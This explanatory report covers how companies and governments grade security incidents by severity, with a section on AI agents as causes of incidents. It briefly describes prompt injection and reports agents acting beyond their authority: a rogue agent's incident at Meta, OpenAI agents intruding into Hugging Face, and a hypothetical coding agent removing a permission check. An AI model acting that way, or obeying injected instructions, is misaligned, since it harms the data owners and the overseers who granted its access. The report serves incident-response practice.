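# Severity levels for security incidents at large technology companies, and how they handle incidents caused by AI

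## Severity levels, security incidents and AI as a cause

Large technology companies sort incidents, from short outages to thefts of customer data, into numbered severity levels, usually written SEV-1, SEV-2 and so on. A lower number means a worse incident. For each level, companies decide in advance who to call, how fast those people must act and who else to tell, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident.

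In an invented example, a company sells payroll software to other firms. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, its on-call engineer notices that some users are being shown payslips from a different firm. She does not know how many people have seen them or when the problem started.

PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* is a generic five-level scale from a company that sells software for alerting on-call engineers. On this scale, a security flaw that exposes customer data is a SEV-1. The engineer would page an incident commander, the person who directs the response, and the company would bring in its executives and notify the public. If she had instead taken the odd payslips for a partial fault affecting a minority of customers, which is a SEV-3, the team that runs the payslip service would still get a high-urgency page, but the company would not involve executives or notify the public. At SEV-5, the level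 for cosmetic bugs, she would just file a ticket.

The level also affects how much risk responders may take. PagerDuty accepts riskier actions in more severe incidents, so a commander could justify taking the whole payslip service offline at SEV-1 but would struggle to justify it for a SEV-4 slowdown. Other companies set the thresholds differently, and some number their levels from 0.

### Events, incidents, vulnerabilities and breaches

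*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is the usual US reference for security incident terms. It is a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An adverse event is an event with a bad consequence, whatever the cause. Someone often has to investigate an adverse event further before calling it an incident.

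They use the definition of "incident" in a 2014 federal law. It covers anything that, without legal authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or of a computer system. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that people can get it when they need it. A violation, or an imminent threat of a violation, of law or of the organization's security policies also counts.

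This definition requires neither an actual loss nor an attacker. Yet all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give involve an attacker, including an attack by a ransomware gang and a phishing campaign. A security rule broken by mistake, whether by an employee or a piece of software, fits the definition but is unlike any of the examples. Incidents caused by AI tend to be of this kind.

A vulnerability is a weakness, in a system or in the procedures and controls around it, that someone or something could "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". It can exist for years without causing an incident. Nelson and colleagues leave "data breach" undefined and advise each organization to define it based on its own circumstances and the laws that apply to it. In ordinary use, a breach is an incident in which data reached people who had no right to it, but legal definitions vary, so whether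 an incident is a breach is partly a legal question.

At the payroll company, each load of the payslip page was an event. The missing permission check that caused the page to show the wrong payslips was a vulnerability, and the resulting exposure was an incident. Whether it was also a breach depends on the law where the employees live.

### Severity, priority and flaw scores

Priority is the order in which people work on problems, and it can differ from severity. The guide by Nelson and colleagues asks responders to estimate an incident's severity and urgency when a report first comes in. After a closer look, responders set the pace of work based on the incident's scope, its likely impact, how time-critical it is and what resources are available. Because resources are limited, the guide advises against handling incidents in order of arrival.

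Suppose the payroll company has blocked the payslip page and then learns that a former contractor's password still opens one of its test servers. The payslip incident is still the more severe of the two, but the company should probably deal with the password first, because it is still a danger and takes only a minute to cancel.

In practice, one number often indicates both severity and priority. PagerDuty describes its lower-numbered levels as more urgent and ties most of them to a type of alert, so an engineer who has set the severity has largely set the priority too. This is convenient for an engineer responding at night, but it also gives people a reason to choose the number for the response they want, regardless of the harm so far.

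A severity level is also different from a score for a software flaw. The standard scoring method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates flaws from 0 to 10, with 10 being the worst, based mainly on how easily an attacker could exploit them and how much damage that could do. A flaw that scores 9.8 may never lead to an incident if the company patches it in time, and a stolen password can lead to a SEV-1 without any scored flaw.

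### Where the practice comes from

Numbered severity levels come from outage management, the work of keeping online services running. PagerDuty's scale still reflects this origin, since nearly every condition on it concerns whether the product works, such as a web app that will not load, a delayed job or a failed machine. The only explicit security condition is the exposure of customer data, which is a SEV-1.

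PagerDuty also encourages companies to tie their levels to measurements, usually the percentage of users or accounts affected. During an outage, monitoring tools can often supply that figure within minutes. An intrusion is harder to measure because the intruder may be hiding. Nelson and colleagues say that working out an incident's magnitude is one of the most challenging parts of the response. Responders who look only at the machines they already know about may underestimate the incident and let it continue elsewhere. A company that uses one scale for both outages and intrusions may therefore have to grade an intrusion before it has the figure the scale requires.

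The stages of a security response have a separate, better documented history. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance to a 1991 publication numbered 800-3. The present guide, Special Publication 800-61, first appeared in 2004. The second revision followed in 2012, and NIST (2025) announced the third on April 3, 2025.

The 2012 version set out a cycle of four phases:

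- preparation
- detection and analysis
- containment, eradication and recovery
- post-incident activity, whose lessons fed the next round of preparation

Containment stops the incident from spreading. Eradication removes what allowed it to persist, such as malware or hijacked accounts. The cycle suited a period when incidents were, according to Nelson and colleagues, relatively rare and a dedicated team could usually handle one in a day or two. They write that incidents are now frequent and far more damaging, and that recovery often takes weeks or months.

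Revision 3 therefore replaces the cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is now part of running the organization and no longer a special team's task. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Staff should often share lessons as soon as they find them, without waiting for recovery to end.

The revision also drops most of the how-to detail, which Nelson and colleagues judged to change too often and vary too much for one static document. They say an incident response policy usually includes guidelines for estimating severity, but they provide no numbered scale, so each company writes its own.

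### AI agents and the three roles of AI

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes the typical agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. A person sets a goal. The model writes a step, such as a database query, and the scaffolding runs it and returns the result to the model, which writes the next step. This repeats until the model finishes or someone stops it. In larger systems, software coordinates several agents.

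The security risk from an AI agent depends on its access. An agent with an engineer's credentials can change anything the engineer can, but faster and often without anyone reviewing each step.

AI can play three roles in a security incident: target, attacker's tool and cause. It is the target when someone steals a model or poisons its training data. It is a tool when a thief who wants the payslips uses a model to write convincing phishing emails, or an agent to probe the payroll company's servers. It is a cause when its own output or action helps cause the incident. The payroll company would have an AI-caused incident if a coding agent, told to speed up the payslip page, removed the permission check because it was slow, or if the agent only suggested the change and an engineer pasted it in.

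Specialists have not settled on this division. NIST held a workshop on the subject on May 14, 2026, and its announcement described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed two categories, "AI under attack", in which AI is the target, and "AI-induced incidents", in which it is the source. The second category includes both misuse and malfunction, so it covers both a government's hackers running operations through accounts with an AI provider and a model that hallucinates.

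Sean McGregor, who directs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, distinguished between accidents and failures, misuse, and security incidents in which the AI system is the target. These categories roughly match AI as cause, tool and target. Nelson's slides for the workshop instead list the roles of victim, deceiver and force-multiplier. A deceiver might write an attacker's phishing messages or serve as a defender's decoy, and a force-multiplier might run an attacker's campaign or help a defender detect intrusions. Nelson's list does not cover AI systems that do damage without an attacker, perhaps because the slides concern a guide to cybersecurity incidents.

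Distinguishing AI as an attacker's tool from AI as the cause of an incident is useful in practice because the two require different responses. Responders can lock out an attacker who uses AI, and the police can pursue them, but the attacker will try something else. When a company's own agent does the damage with no attacker involved, the company itself gave the agent access and needs to fix its own permissions, instructions and monitoring.

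Some cases are borderline. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, and the agent carries them out. Raunak and Cihon classify this as an attack on AI. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so prompt injection can't be the primary cause of a "control incident", their category for significant agent actions that nobody directed. McGregor counts some misuse as a security incident, such as when a user gets a provider's hosted model to serve a request it is not supposed to serve.

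The AI's role in an incident also doesn't determine what kind of harm results. As NIST, NSA and CISA point out, an agent can break into another company's systems without an attacker directing it. That company then has an ordinary cybersecurity incident. From here on, the main subject is AI as a cause.

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

US agencies in late 2026 write "super intelligence", or SI, where most other sources write AI. President Trump signed the order to replace the older term on September 29, 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order defines SI as the technologies that the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). An "SI agent" in a federal document is therefore an AI agent, even though "superintelligence" in the industry usually means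 AI that surpasses human minds.

The order does not apply to statutes, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Giella found both terms on several federal departments' websites. The trade press has also mostly kept the old term. For example, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses "AI agents" in its headline, although the joint guidance it covers is about "SI agents".

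In May, NIST held a workshop on "AI Incident Management" with more than 400 participants. The workshop report, IR 8621, is titled *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2, announced the report under that name and lists updating SP 800-61 among future work.

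## How large companies define their severity levels

Companies write their own severity scales, commonly with three, four or five levels, according to *Incident Severity Levels 1-5 Explained*, a guide from Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Each company also decides where the top level starts and whether a leak of customer data belongs on the same scale as a website outage.

Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, describes five levels in its training unit *Understand Critical Incidents*, from Sev0 for the most customer impact to Sev4 for the least. Atlassian, which makes the Jira ticketing system, describes its three levels in *How to run a major incident management process*. PagerDuty's generic scale, adapted from its internal one, has five levels.

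The evidence for Meta's severity scale is press coverage of its March 2026 incident. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the incident was rated Sev 1, the second-highest level, so the highest is presumably Sev 0. Futurism says Meta uses the scale to rank security incidents, but it is unclear from this whether Meta also uses it for outages.

| Company | Levels | Top level | What puts an incident there | Where security comes in |
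|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 5 | Sev0 | The most customer impact, with more than one customer affected | No separate criteria, though the security team may join the response |
| Atlassian | 3 | SEV 1 | A customer-facing service is down for all customers | One of several "other factors" that can change the level |
| PagerDuty | 5 | SEV-1 | A critical state hitting many customers, a long and severe impairment, or a flaw that exposes customer data | One explicit condition on the general scale |
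| Meta, per The Decoder | At least 2 | Above Sev 1, presumably Sev 0 | Not established | Press reports describe a scale for security incidents |

None of the three published scales is only for security incidents. Salesforce assigns its levels using "predetermined criteria" that the training unit does not list.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish severity grades that their cloud customers use for support requests. Microsoft's Azure, for example, has grades from A to C. These grades describe how badly a problem is holding up one customer's work. Microsoft also rates flaws in its software. None of these ratings measures the severity of a security incident at the company itself. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, does publish a four-level incident scale in its handbook.

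The same severity number can mean different things at different companies. Sev 1 is the most severe level at Atlassian and PagerDuty, but Meta and Salesforce each have a more severe one. Comparing where each company starts its full response is more useful. Atlassian and PagerDuty both treat SEV 1 and SEV 2 as major incidents. Salesforce treats Sev0, Sev1 and Sev2 as critical if the problem affects more than one customer. If it affects only one, there is no Sev0 and only Sev1 is critical. So for a widespread problem, all three companies start their full response at level 2, which means it covers two of Atlassian's three levels, two of PagerDuty's five and three of Salesforce's five.

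Splunk advises companies to use one set of levels everywhere, because managers and engineers who deal with several products get confused when each product has its own definitions. It also advises having as few levels as possible. People waste time choosing between levels when there are too many, though having too few puts quite different incidents in the same group.

Definitions written for outages fit data theft badly, though using one scale for both makes it easier to tell an executive how worried to be. Salesforce defines an incident as an issue with its services that affects customers' ability to use its products. A thief who copies a customer database leaves the product working, so the theft does not fit this definition. Salesforce no doubt responds to such thefts, but its published levels don't show how it would grade one. PagerDuty partly covers this gap by including in SEV-2 any other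 event that an employee thinks needs an incident response.

### What the levels measure

The most common criterion is how many people an incident affects. Atlassian separates its top two levels only by this criterion. A customer-facing service that is down for all customers is a SEV 1, and one that is down for only some is a SEV 2. In Splunk's sample definitions, a SEV 1 affects "a large number of users" and a SEV 2 affects a limited number. PagerDuty advises using percentages to make such phrases more exact.

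Companies also have to decide what to count. Salesforce counts customers, which are organizations, so a fault that stops a bank with 50,000 staff from working is a one-customer problem, while a fault at two dental practices is a multi-customer problem. According to the training unit, Salesforce aims to give the same level of service whether 1 or 1,000 customers are affected, but under its own grid it handles a Sev2 differently in the two cases. Percentages can also mislead, especially at very large companies, because 0.1% of two billion accounts is two million.

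Data sensitivity matters less in company severity scales than one might expect. PagerDuty's SEV-1 condition on exposed customer data applies equally to email addresses and medical records, whether or not anyone has looked at them. Responders therefore don't have to count records or search logs before acting. A company that stores personal data in nearly every system would probably need finer distinctions to avoid declaring SEV-1s constantly.

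CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, the instructions by which US agencies report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, offer one finer version. They list eight options for the effect on information, apparently from mildest to worst:

- no known impact
- a suspected but unconfirmed loss
- a breach of personal data
- a breach of proprietary information, such as trade secrets
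- destruction of a non-critical system
- theft of data about a critical system
- theft of core credentials, such as an administrator's password
- destruction of a critical system

Core credentials rank well above personal records, presumably because a thief can use them to get at everything else.

PagerDuty's scale accounts for duration by including severe impairments that last long enough to break a service-level agreement, the contract in which a company promises its customers a certain standard of service. Atlassian has its responders ask when an incident started but puts no time limit in its definitions. *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea*, a paper from the think tank CSIS that compares national scales and proposes one for South Korea, takes a more systematic approach by tying the limit to how long a system can safely be down. It rates an interruption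 high if it exceeds the target recovery time, which can be three hours for critical South Korean government systems and is generally 12 hours for essential US government functions.

Time limits like these suit outages, where the harm grows by the hour. The harm from exposed data depends less on duration. A short exposure gives fewer people the chance to look, but a script can copy a database in minutes.

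None of the three published company scales requires an active attacker for any level, though government scales often do. The CSIS proposal rates intent high for state-sponsored groups and international hacking organizations, medium for criminals who want money, and low for opportunistic or unintentional actors. It makes sense to consider attackers because they may not have finished. The *National Cyber Incident Classification Handbook*, a guide for governments from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), notes that states have to judge whether an incident will move to more important victims, spread to other organizations or happen again, which requires understanding the attacker's motives.

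According to the same handbook, many incidents come from mistakes or technical failures, and human error alone can cause data breaches that matter for national security. This is a reason not to weigh intent too heavily, because a scale that lowers the score for accidents will understate these incidents, along with most of those in which an AI agent did the damage without an attacker.

The company scales leave out reversibility, which is strange because a service can be restored after an outage, but a file can't be recalled once strangers have downloaded it. CISA sorts incidents into four recovery categories: recovery time is predictable with the organization's existing resources, predictable with additional ones, or unpredictable, or recovery is impossible, as when a thief has posted sensitive data publicly. CSIS found that countries use this criterion only selectively. PagerDuty's scale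 comes closest with two SEV-3 conditions, though both concern harm that hasn't happened yet rather than harm that can't be undone: a problem likely to become a SEV-2 if nobody acts, and a service that has lost its backup and would go down if one more machine failed.

Severity definitions also mostly leave out legal exposure. Salesforce warns that critical incidents can lead to regulatory penalties and lists its lawyers among the teams that may join a response, but it does not present legal risk as a reason to raise the level. PagerDuty's condition about service-level agreements covers a contractual form of legal exposure. Legal risk is probably left out because it takes too long to assess. An engineer can see at once that a page is not loading, but lawyers may need days to work out which countries' laws apply to a leak. A company can avoid this delay by setting the level without considering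 legal risk and calling a lawyer whenever personal data is involved, whatever the level.

### The same event on two scales

By Atlassian's definition, a 15-minute outage of an online service is a SEV 1 if the service is down for every customer. The plain reading of PagerDuty's definitions makes the same outage a SEV-2, which includes a web app being unavailable for most or all users. Responders could still argue for SEV-1 if they thought the system was in a "critical state", or if 15 minutes was long enough to break a service-level agreement.

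Both companies would run a major incident response, so customers might not notice a difference. But comparing the two companies' incident statistics would be misleading, because the company with Atlassian's definitions would record more SEV 1s for identical outages and look less reliable.

Two scales with the same wording can rate the same incident differently if their thresholds differ. The CSIS proposal includes the number of people affected under economic impact, with separate thresholds for each country. In South Korea, an incident is medium if it affects between 1 and 10 million people and high above that. In the United States, medium starts at 8 million and high at 72 million. An incident affecting two million people, with modest financial losses, would therefore be medium in South Korea and low in the United States. The high threshold is about a fifth of the population in both countries,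 so the proposal is consistent in measuring the share of a nation affected.

### Scoring by formula

All the scales above require someone to judge whether an incident fits a written description. The US government has tried to replace part of that judgment with arithmetic. A 2016 presidential directive created a national severity scale from 0 to 5. Harry and Gallagher (2017), in *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events*, objected that the directive gave no standard way to decide where an incident belongs on the scale. The National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) is a method for making that decision.

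NCISS has eight factors, which CISA describes as follows:

- Functional impact is the effect on the organization's ability to provide its services.
- Observed activity is what the attacker has been seen doing. It is based on the method of attack, if known.
- Location of observed activity is how deep in the network the activity took place, on seven levels from the outer edge of the business network to the safety systems of an industrial plant.
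- Actor characterization is the type of attacker.
- Information impact is the kind of data lost, compromised or corrupted.
- Recoverability is how much time and help the organization needs to recover.
- Cross-sector dependency is a weighting based on an analysis of how sectors depend on each other.
- Potential impact is how much the country would suffer if the organization's service were lost completely.

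CISA's staff assess three of the eight (the actor, the cross-sector dependency and the potential impact), so the reporting agency does not have to fill those in. CISA returns a risk rating within an hour of receiving the report.

The calculation is a weighted average, as OSCE's *Cyber Incident Classification* explains. Each factor has a weight, and each possible answer has a value. The scorer multiplies the value of the chosen answer by the factor's weight and adds up the results, which gives a score between 0 and 100. In symbols, with w for a weight and v for a value:

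score = (w1 × v1 + w2 × v2 + … + w8 × v8) / (w1 + w2 + … + w8)

If every factor's values run from 0 to 100, so does the average. Otherwise, the scorer has to normalize the total by subtracting the lowest possible total, dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals, and multiplying by 100. Scores then range from 0, for an incident with the mildest answer to every question, to 100, for one with the worst answer to every question.

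The score places the incident in a colored band. CISA defines the bands mainly by how likely the incident is to affect public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties:

| Band | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
| Severe (red) | Likely to have a significant impact |
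| High (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable impact, including on public confidence |
| Medium (yellow) | May have an impact |
| Low (green) | Unlikely to have an impact |
| Baseline, minor (blue) | Highly unlikely to have an impact |
| Baseline, negligible (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an online calculator from the federal incident response center, uses the same method as the government's internal system but with different numbers, which it calls "notional". It recommends that organizations change the options and values to suit their own operations and risks, so a company could adopt the method but would have to choose its own weights.

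### A worked example

In this invented case, a large social network changes the permissions on an internal tool by mistake. For two hours, 500 employees can open the records of two million users without authorization. The service keeps running throughout. The company corrects the permissions, and its logs show that nobody copied anything.

The weights, values and cut-offs here are invented, and CISA's would differ. The weights add up to 100%, and each value is out of 100.

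| Factor | Weight | Answer chosen | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 20% | No impact to services | 10 | 2 |
| Observed activity | 10% | No attacker activity | 0 | 0 |
| Location | 10% | Business network (level 2 of 7) | 30 | 3 |
| Actor | 10% | No attacker | 0 | 0 |
| Information impact | 20% | Breach of personal data | 40 | 8 |
| Recoverability | 10% | Predictable with existing resources | 0 | 0 |
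| Cross-sector dependency | 5% | Low | 20 | 1 |
| Potential impact | 15% | Fairly high, since the network is large | 60 | 9 |
| Total | 100% | | | 23 |

For information impact, for example, the scorer takes 20% of 40 to get 8 points. Suppose Low starts at 25, Medium at 40, High at 55, Severe at 70 and Emergency at 85. A score of 23 is then near the top of the Baseline band.

The score does not depend on the two million users, the 500 employees or the two hours. CISA asks agencies to report how many systems, records and users an incident affected, but those counts are not among the eight factors. If the tool had exposed 200 users, the score would still be 23. Nine of the 23 points come from potential impact, which depends on how important the company is, not on the leak.

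Small changes in the circumstances can affect the score more than the number of victims does. If one of the 500 employees had posted the records online, recovery would be impossible, so recoverability would go from 0 to 100. That would add 10 points, for a total of 33, which is Low. If a foreign intelligence service, rather than the employees, had been reading the records, observed activity and actor might both go to 100, adding 20 points to the original score for a total of 43, which is Medium.

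The original leak would be a SEV-1 on PagerDuty's scale, and Meta gave its second-highest grade to a similar exposure in March 2026. The same leak could rank near the bottom of a national scale because national scales serve a different purpose. According to the OSCE handbook, they help a government decide when to intervene and which agency is responsible. The leak requires an immediate response from the social network's engineers and perhaps its lawyers, but probably not from the government.

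### The UK's categories

The UK government defines severity in words, without a formula. *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) sets out the National Cyber Security Centre's six categories, which date from 2018 and apply to every kind of victim, from government departments to individuals.

| Category | What qualifies | Who typically leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating the technical work |
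| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, a large proportion of the population or the economy | NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organization or on wider or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organization, or considerable risk to a large one or to wider or local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
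| 5. Moderate | An attack on a small organization, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Law enforcement |
| 6. Localised | An attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organization | Local police |

The category depends on how important the victim is and how far the attack has gone. An attack that has a serious impact on a large organization is Category 3. An attack that has the same impact on a medium-sized organization, or only poses a considerable risk to a large one, is Category 4. If there are only early signs of activity against a large organization, the incident is Category 5.

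The social network's leak doesn't clearly fit any of the NCSC's categories, because the definitions of Categories 1 to 4 all begin with "a cyber attack" and the other two cover only attacks and early signs of hostile activity. If a hacker had seen the same records, the incident would probably be a Category 3 or 4, depending on whether the NCSC thought the impact on the company was serious. The number of users would matter only for Category 2, and two million is about 3% of the UK population, which is hard to call a large proportion.

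Two people could easily interpret "serious" and "considerable" differently. The UK limits this problem by allowing only the NCSC and its law enforcement counterparts, including the National Crime Agency, to categorize incidents. The Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* lists the names of the six categories for public bodies but omits the full descriptions, on the grounds that assessing incidents is not those bodies' job.

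For a victim, the category mainly determines who gets in touch. *Reporting to the NCSC*, the Local Government Association's advice for English and Welsh councils, says they should expect to work with central government, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC on a Category 2 or 3 incident. For Categories 4 to 6, the NCSC typically passes the details to the National Crime Agency, which assigns any criminal investigation to a regional or local police force.

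Another British scale, from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, ranks incidents from 1 to 5 based on factors such as the population affected and the financial impact (IT Brew, 2025). It is meant to tell the public which incidents experts consider the most damaging. A 5 is the worst, the reverse of the NCSC's numbering.

### What a weighted sum gains and hides

The main advantage of a formula is consistency, because two analysts who choose the same eight answers get the same score. If their scores differ, they can go down the list and find where they disagree. With the UK's definitions, they could only argue about what "serious" means. LIFARS (2018), a security firm's summary of NCISS, describes the mixture of fixed options and analysts' assessments as an attempt to minimize individual bias. A score also helps an agency rank reports when it receives many at once.

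However, the scores are consistent only if analysts answer the questions in the same way. The social network's leak had no attacker, so observed activity scored 0 in the example. A second analyst might treat the leak as the final stage of an attack, because an unauthorized person could read the data, and score observed activity 100. The overall score would then rise to 33 and the band to Low, even though both analysts had followed the method and agreed on the facts.

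The weights are also a matter of opinion. LIFARS notes that the score is not meant to be absolute, because organizations will care about different factors. A company that worried most about privacy could double the weight of information impact to 40% and reduce functional impact to 5% and potential impact to 10%. The leak would then score 26.5 and move up to Low. Someone who saw only the final score would not know that the choice of weights had determined the severity level.

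A more serious problem is that an average lets a good answer cancel out a bad one. In the example, information impact contributes at most 20 points, so the worst possible loss of information could stay in the Baseline band if the other answers were mild enough. On PagerDuty's scale, by contrast, meeting any one SEV-1 condition is enough, so a customer-data leak is a SEV-1 however well the website is running.

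The score can also conflict with the definition of its band. An incident in the upper Baseline band should be "highly unlikely" to affect public confidence, but a leak of two million people's records might well affect it. Medium is the band for incidents that "may" do so, so an analyst who started from the definitions could reasonably rate the leak two bands higher than one who calculated the score.

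Connected incidents are even harder to score. If an intruder uses the same flaw to enter 30 companies, each break-in may score low even though the campaign as a whole is alarming. OSCE reports that the US approach considers whether incidents are connected and how to combine them. But CSIS finds that NCISS handles simultaneous related incidents poorly and relies on expert judgment, which can make the results less consistent. LIFARS also leaves such cases to human intervention.

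A company could use a scoring formula but set minimum grades for some incidents. For example, any confirmed exposure of customer data might start at SEV-2, with the formula used only to decide whether to go higher. This would make the system less simple, but a serious leak could no longer get the lowest grade because the website was still working normally.

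## How a grade is set, raised and lowered during an incident

The first grade is an estimate by whoever notices the problem, and several people may revise it before the incident closes. At the payroll company, on PagerDuty's scale, it might go like this:

| Time | Who decides | What they know | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 1:55 | Support employee | One customer has sent a screenshot of a stranger's payslip | SEV-3 |
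| 2:10 | On-call engineer | Several users see payslips from another firm, for unknown reasons | SEV-1 |
| 3:05 | Incident commander | Engineers have blocked the payslip page | SEV-1 |
| Monday | Incident commander | Logs show that 340 people opened a stranger's payslip | SEV-1 |
| A week later | Review meeting | The cause and the full extent | SEV-1 |

### From alert to first grade

At Atlassian, whoever detects an incident logs it and picks its grade, whether that person is a technician or a customer service representative. This happens before the incident reaches the team that will fix it, so someone who knows little about the system may set the first grade.

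An incident's grade can determine how soon an engineer looks at it. *DeepTriage* (2020), a paper on Microsoft's cloud services, describes levels from 0 to 4. The incident system calls an on-call engineer for a high-priority incident, such as a Sev 0, 1 or 2, and tries a second engineer if the first doesn't answer. A Sev 4 can typically wait two or three days. A leak logged as a Sev 3 when it should be a Sev 2 may sit in a queue until morning. An incident has no grade until someone recognizes it, which can take a while. OpenAI, for example, missed early signs of its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026.

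At Google, AI models group related alerts and rank them by potential severity, according to Google Cloud's *Data incident response process*. The on-call responder then checks whether the report describes a real data incident, makes the first assessment of its severity and assigns an incident commander.

This early sorting is called triage. In its published guidance on security crises, Google tells the engineer to decide whether a report is a false alarm, an easily corrected problem or a complex and potentially damaging one. The engineer asks what data someone on the affected system could reach, which other systems trust it, whether other defenses still block an attacker, and whether the attack looks targeted. The engineer then settles on the highest likely level of risk rather than the worst conceivable one.

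An incident's severity depends heavily on the company. Google gives the example of ransomware, which one engineer can handle with a standard procedure on a network that runs only approved software, but which may be a crisis on a network with few defenses, where the security team can't see which machines are infected. An automatic detector that bases its grade only on the malware will give both companies the same level.

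Someone also has to declare the incident. Google wants responders to announce explicitly that there is an incident and who commands it, to avoid misunderstanding. This is often difficult. *What does the term severity mean*, by Adaptive Capacity Labs, a firm that studies how companies respond to incidents, reports that responders in many of the events the firm examined asked each other whether this was "now an actual incident". Declaring an incident is a separate decision from grading it. PagerDuty lets employees start a coordinated response to a SEV-3 if they need one, and the commander then decides whether the full process is necessary.

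### Assuming the higher grade

Under PagerDuty's "Always Assume The Worst" rule, anyone unsure between two levels should treat the incident as the more severe one, because an incident "is not the time to discuss or litigate severities". They can discuss the level in the review instead. In the payroll example, the engineer at 2:10 can't tell whether the payslips are real or demonstration data, so she declares a SEV-1 before finding out.

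The rule makes sense when under-reacting costs much more than over-reacting. Let p be the probability that the incident deserves the higher grade, M the cost of under-reacting if it does, and F the cost of a needless full response if it doesn't. The higher grade is cheaper on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a needless SEV-1 wastes 20 hours of staff time, and grading a real leak too low does harm equivalent to 380 hours. The engineer should then choose SEV-1 if the chance that the payslips are real is above 20 / (20 + 380), or 5%. If she is 90% sure they are fake, that chance is still 10%, so she should choose SEV-1.

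But with a threshold of 5%, up to 19 in 20 of the cases a company acts on near that threshold will be false alarms. Repeated false alarms make responders slower and more skeptical, which the calculation leaves out because it treats each incident separately. Many companies already have more incidents than they can handle. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work in which large organizations had up to 232 security incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. *How Incidental are the Incidents*, a study of 18 online services at a multinational technology company, found that many reported incidents did not matter.

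The other problem is that the levels stop distinguishing incidents from one another. If half of all incidents are SEV-1s, a manager with three of them open needs another way to decide which to handle first. Freitas and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well severity labels identify the incidents that need attention first. Security experts reviewed the incident queues of 1,000 customer organizations and picked those incidents without seeing any automatic ranking. Sorting by severity label put 52.1% of the experts' top ten in its own top ten, compared with 13.7% for sorting by time and 92.8% for Microsoft's own ranking model.

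The labels were much better than having no labels, but they missed nearly half of what the experts considered most urgent. Freitas and colleagues blame the coarseness of the levels and their inconsistent use across security products. Detection software assigned the labels, so the result does not show that cautious engineers inflate grades. The result also measures priority rather than severity, and Microsoft was testing its own product.

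A company can avoid inflating its grades. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that at Facebook, which then had three levels, about 81% of incidents involving the core devices of its data center network were SEV3s, 15% were SEV2s and 4% were SEV1s. These were equipment failures, though, not intrusions.

Over-grading an intrusion can also alert the attacker. PagerDuty's response to a SEV-1 includes notifying the public, and Google warns that an attacker who learns of the investigation may go quiet or start destroying things. Google lists changing passwords and taking systems offline before responders know the full scope as common mistakes. Google also says reviews rarely find that responding five minutes sooner would have helped. A company can still assume the higher grade for an intrusion, but it should probably let the commander hold back the more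 visible steps.

### Raising and lowering the grade

Once responders are at work, the incident commander usually controls the grade. Atlassian's incident manager asks what customers are seeing, how many are affected, when the problem started and how many support cases it has produced, and then changes the level if necessary. Google Cloud bases severity on five things:

- the potential for harm to customers, third parties and Google
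- whether someone may have destroyed, accessed or altered data
- the type of data
- the effect on customers' ability to use the service
- whether the incident is isolated, continuing or contained

The commander and other leads go back over these periodically as they learn more.

Grades often need to rise because incidents grow. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of companies' incident reports, found that an initial failure commonly cascades through a system. In one case, a brief network outage led to more than 24 hours of degraded service because the software managing the databases rearranged them in a way that other programs couldn't handle. A grade that fit the network outage in its first minute would have been far too low for the whole incident.

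Companies disagree about whether to lower a grade as an incident is brought under control. At Facebook, the level recorded the incident's "high watermark", and engineers never lowered it because they had made progress. The incident would still be a SEV-1 at 3:05, when the payroll company blocks the page. Google Cloud considers containment when it sets severity, so a contained incident could presumably drop a level. Facebook's approach gives better records, since stopping a leak doesn't make it less serious, but Google's is more useful for deciding how many people should still be working at 4:00. A company that wants both benefits could keep the severity fixed and lower the priority.

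Lowering a grade because it was based on wrong information is different. If Monday's logs showed that all the payslips were demonstration data, the company never had a SEV-1, and even Facebook's rule, as written, would not prevent the company from correcting the grade.

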